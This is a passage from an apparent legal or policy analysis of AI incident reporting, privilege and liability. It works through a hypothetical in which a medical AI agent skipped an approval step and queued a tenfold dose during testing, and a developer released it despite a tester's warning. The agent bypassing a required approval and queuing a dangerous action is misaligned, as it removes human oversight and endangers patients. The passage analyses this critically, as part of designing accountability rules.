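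The prosecutor can build a case from the same logs and messages but cannot use the engineer's review, even against the engineer, because the privilege applies in every proceeding, not only those against the developer.

### If the team had known more in March

In a variation of this case, the agent in the March test skipped an approval step and also queued a tenfold dose. A tester wrote in the team's chat that this could kill a patient, but the developer released the agent on schedule.

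| Document | What changes |
|---|---|
| The agent's logs | The same people can obtain them, but they now show the exact error that later endangered a patient |
| Staff chat messages | The same people can obtain them, and the tester's warning becomes the main evidence against the developer |
| The engineer's two-page review | It stays closed to the plaintiff, prosecutor and journalist, provided it does not conceal the March overdose |
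| The report submitted to NIST | The same, but NIST would have stronger grounds to ask the regulator for an immediate suspension |
| The fact sheet | It still lists the March test; leaving the test out would now be hard to excuse as an oversight |
| The patch notes | The same people can obtain them, but a vague note about "improved approvals" would look evasive |

The regulator could now argue that the release was grossly negligent. If the argument succeeded, the developer would lose the sanction waiver, and the regulator could use the test log and the tester's message to fine it for the near miss. The family would have a much stronger case, perhaps including a claim for punitive damages. The prosecutor might have enough evidence to charge whoever read the warning and approved the release and, like the regulator and the family, would not need the engineer's review.

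The developer would also have less reason to report, because it could expect to lose the waiver and the fact sheet would lead everyone to the March test. Its lawyers might advise it to say nothing and hope that the nurse's discovery went no further. A legal duty to report serious near misses, with a penalty for silence, would make that advice riskier to follow. The protection for individuals would too, since the nurse, the tester and the engineer could each report to NIST without the developer's permission.

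If the developer did report but left the overdose out of both documents, it would forfeit the privilege. The family could then read the engineer's two pages, even though the engineer may have written them honestly and had no part in the concealment. The forfeiture clause should therefore apply only to the person or company that concealed the fact. The family could then use the review against the developer, but a prosecutor still could not use it against the engineer.
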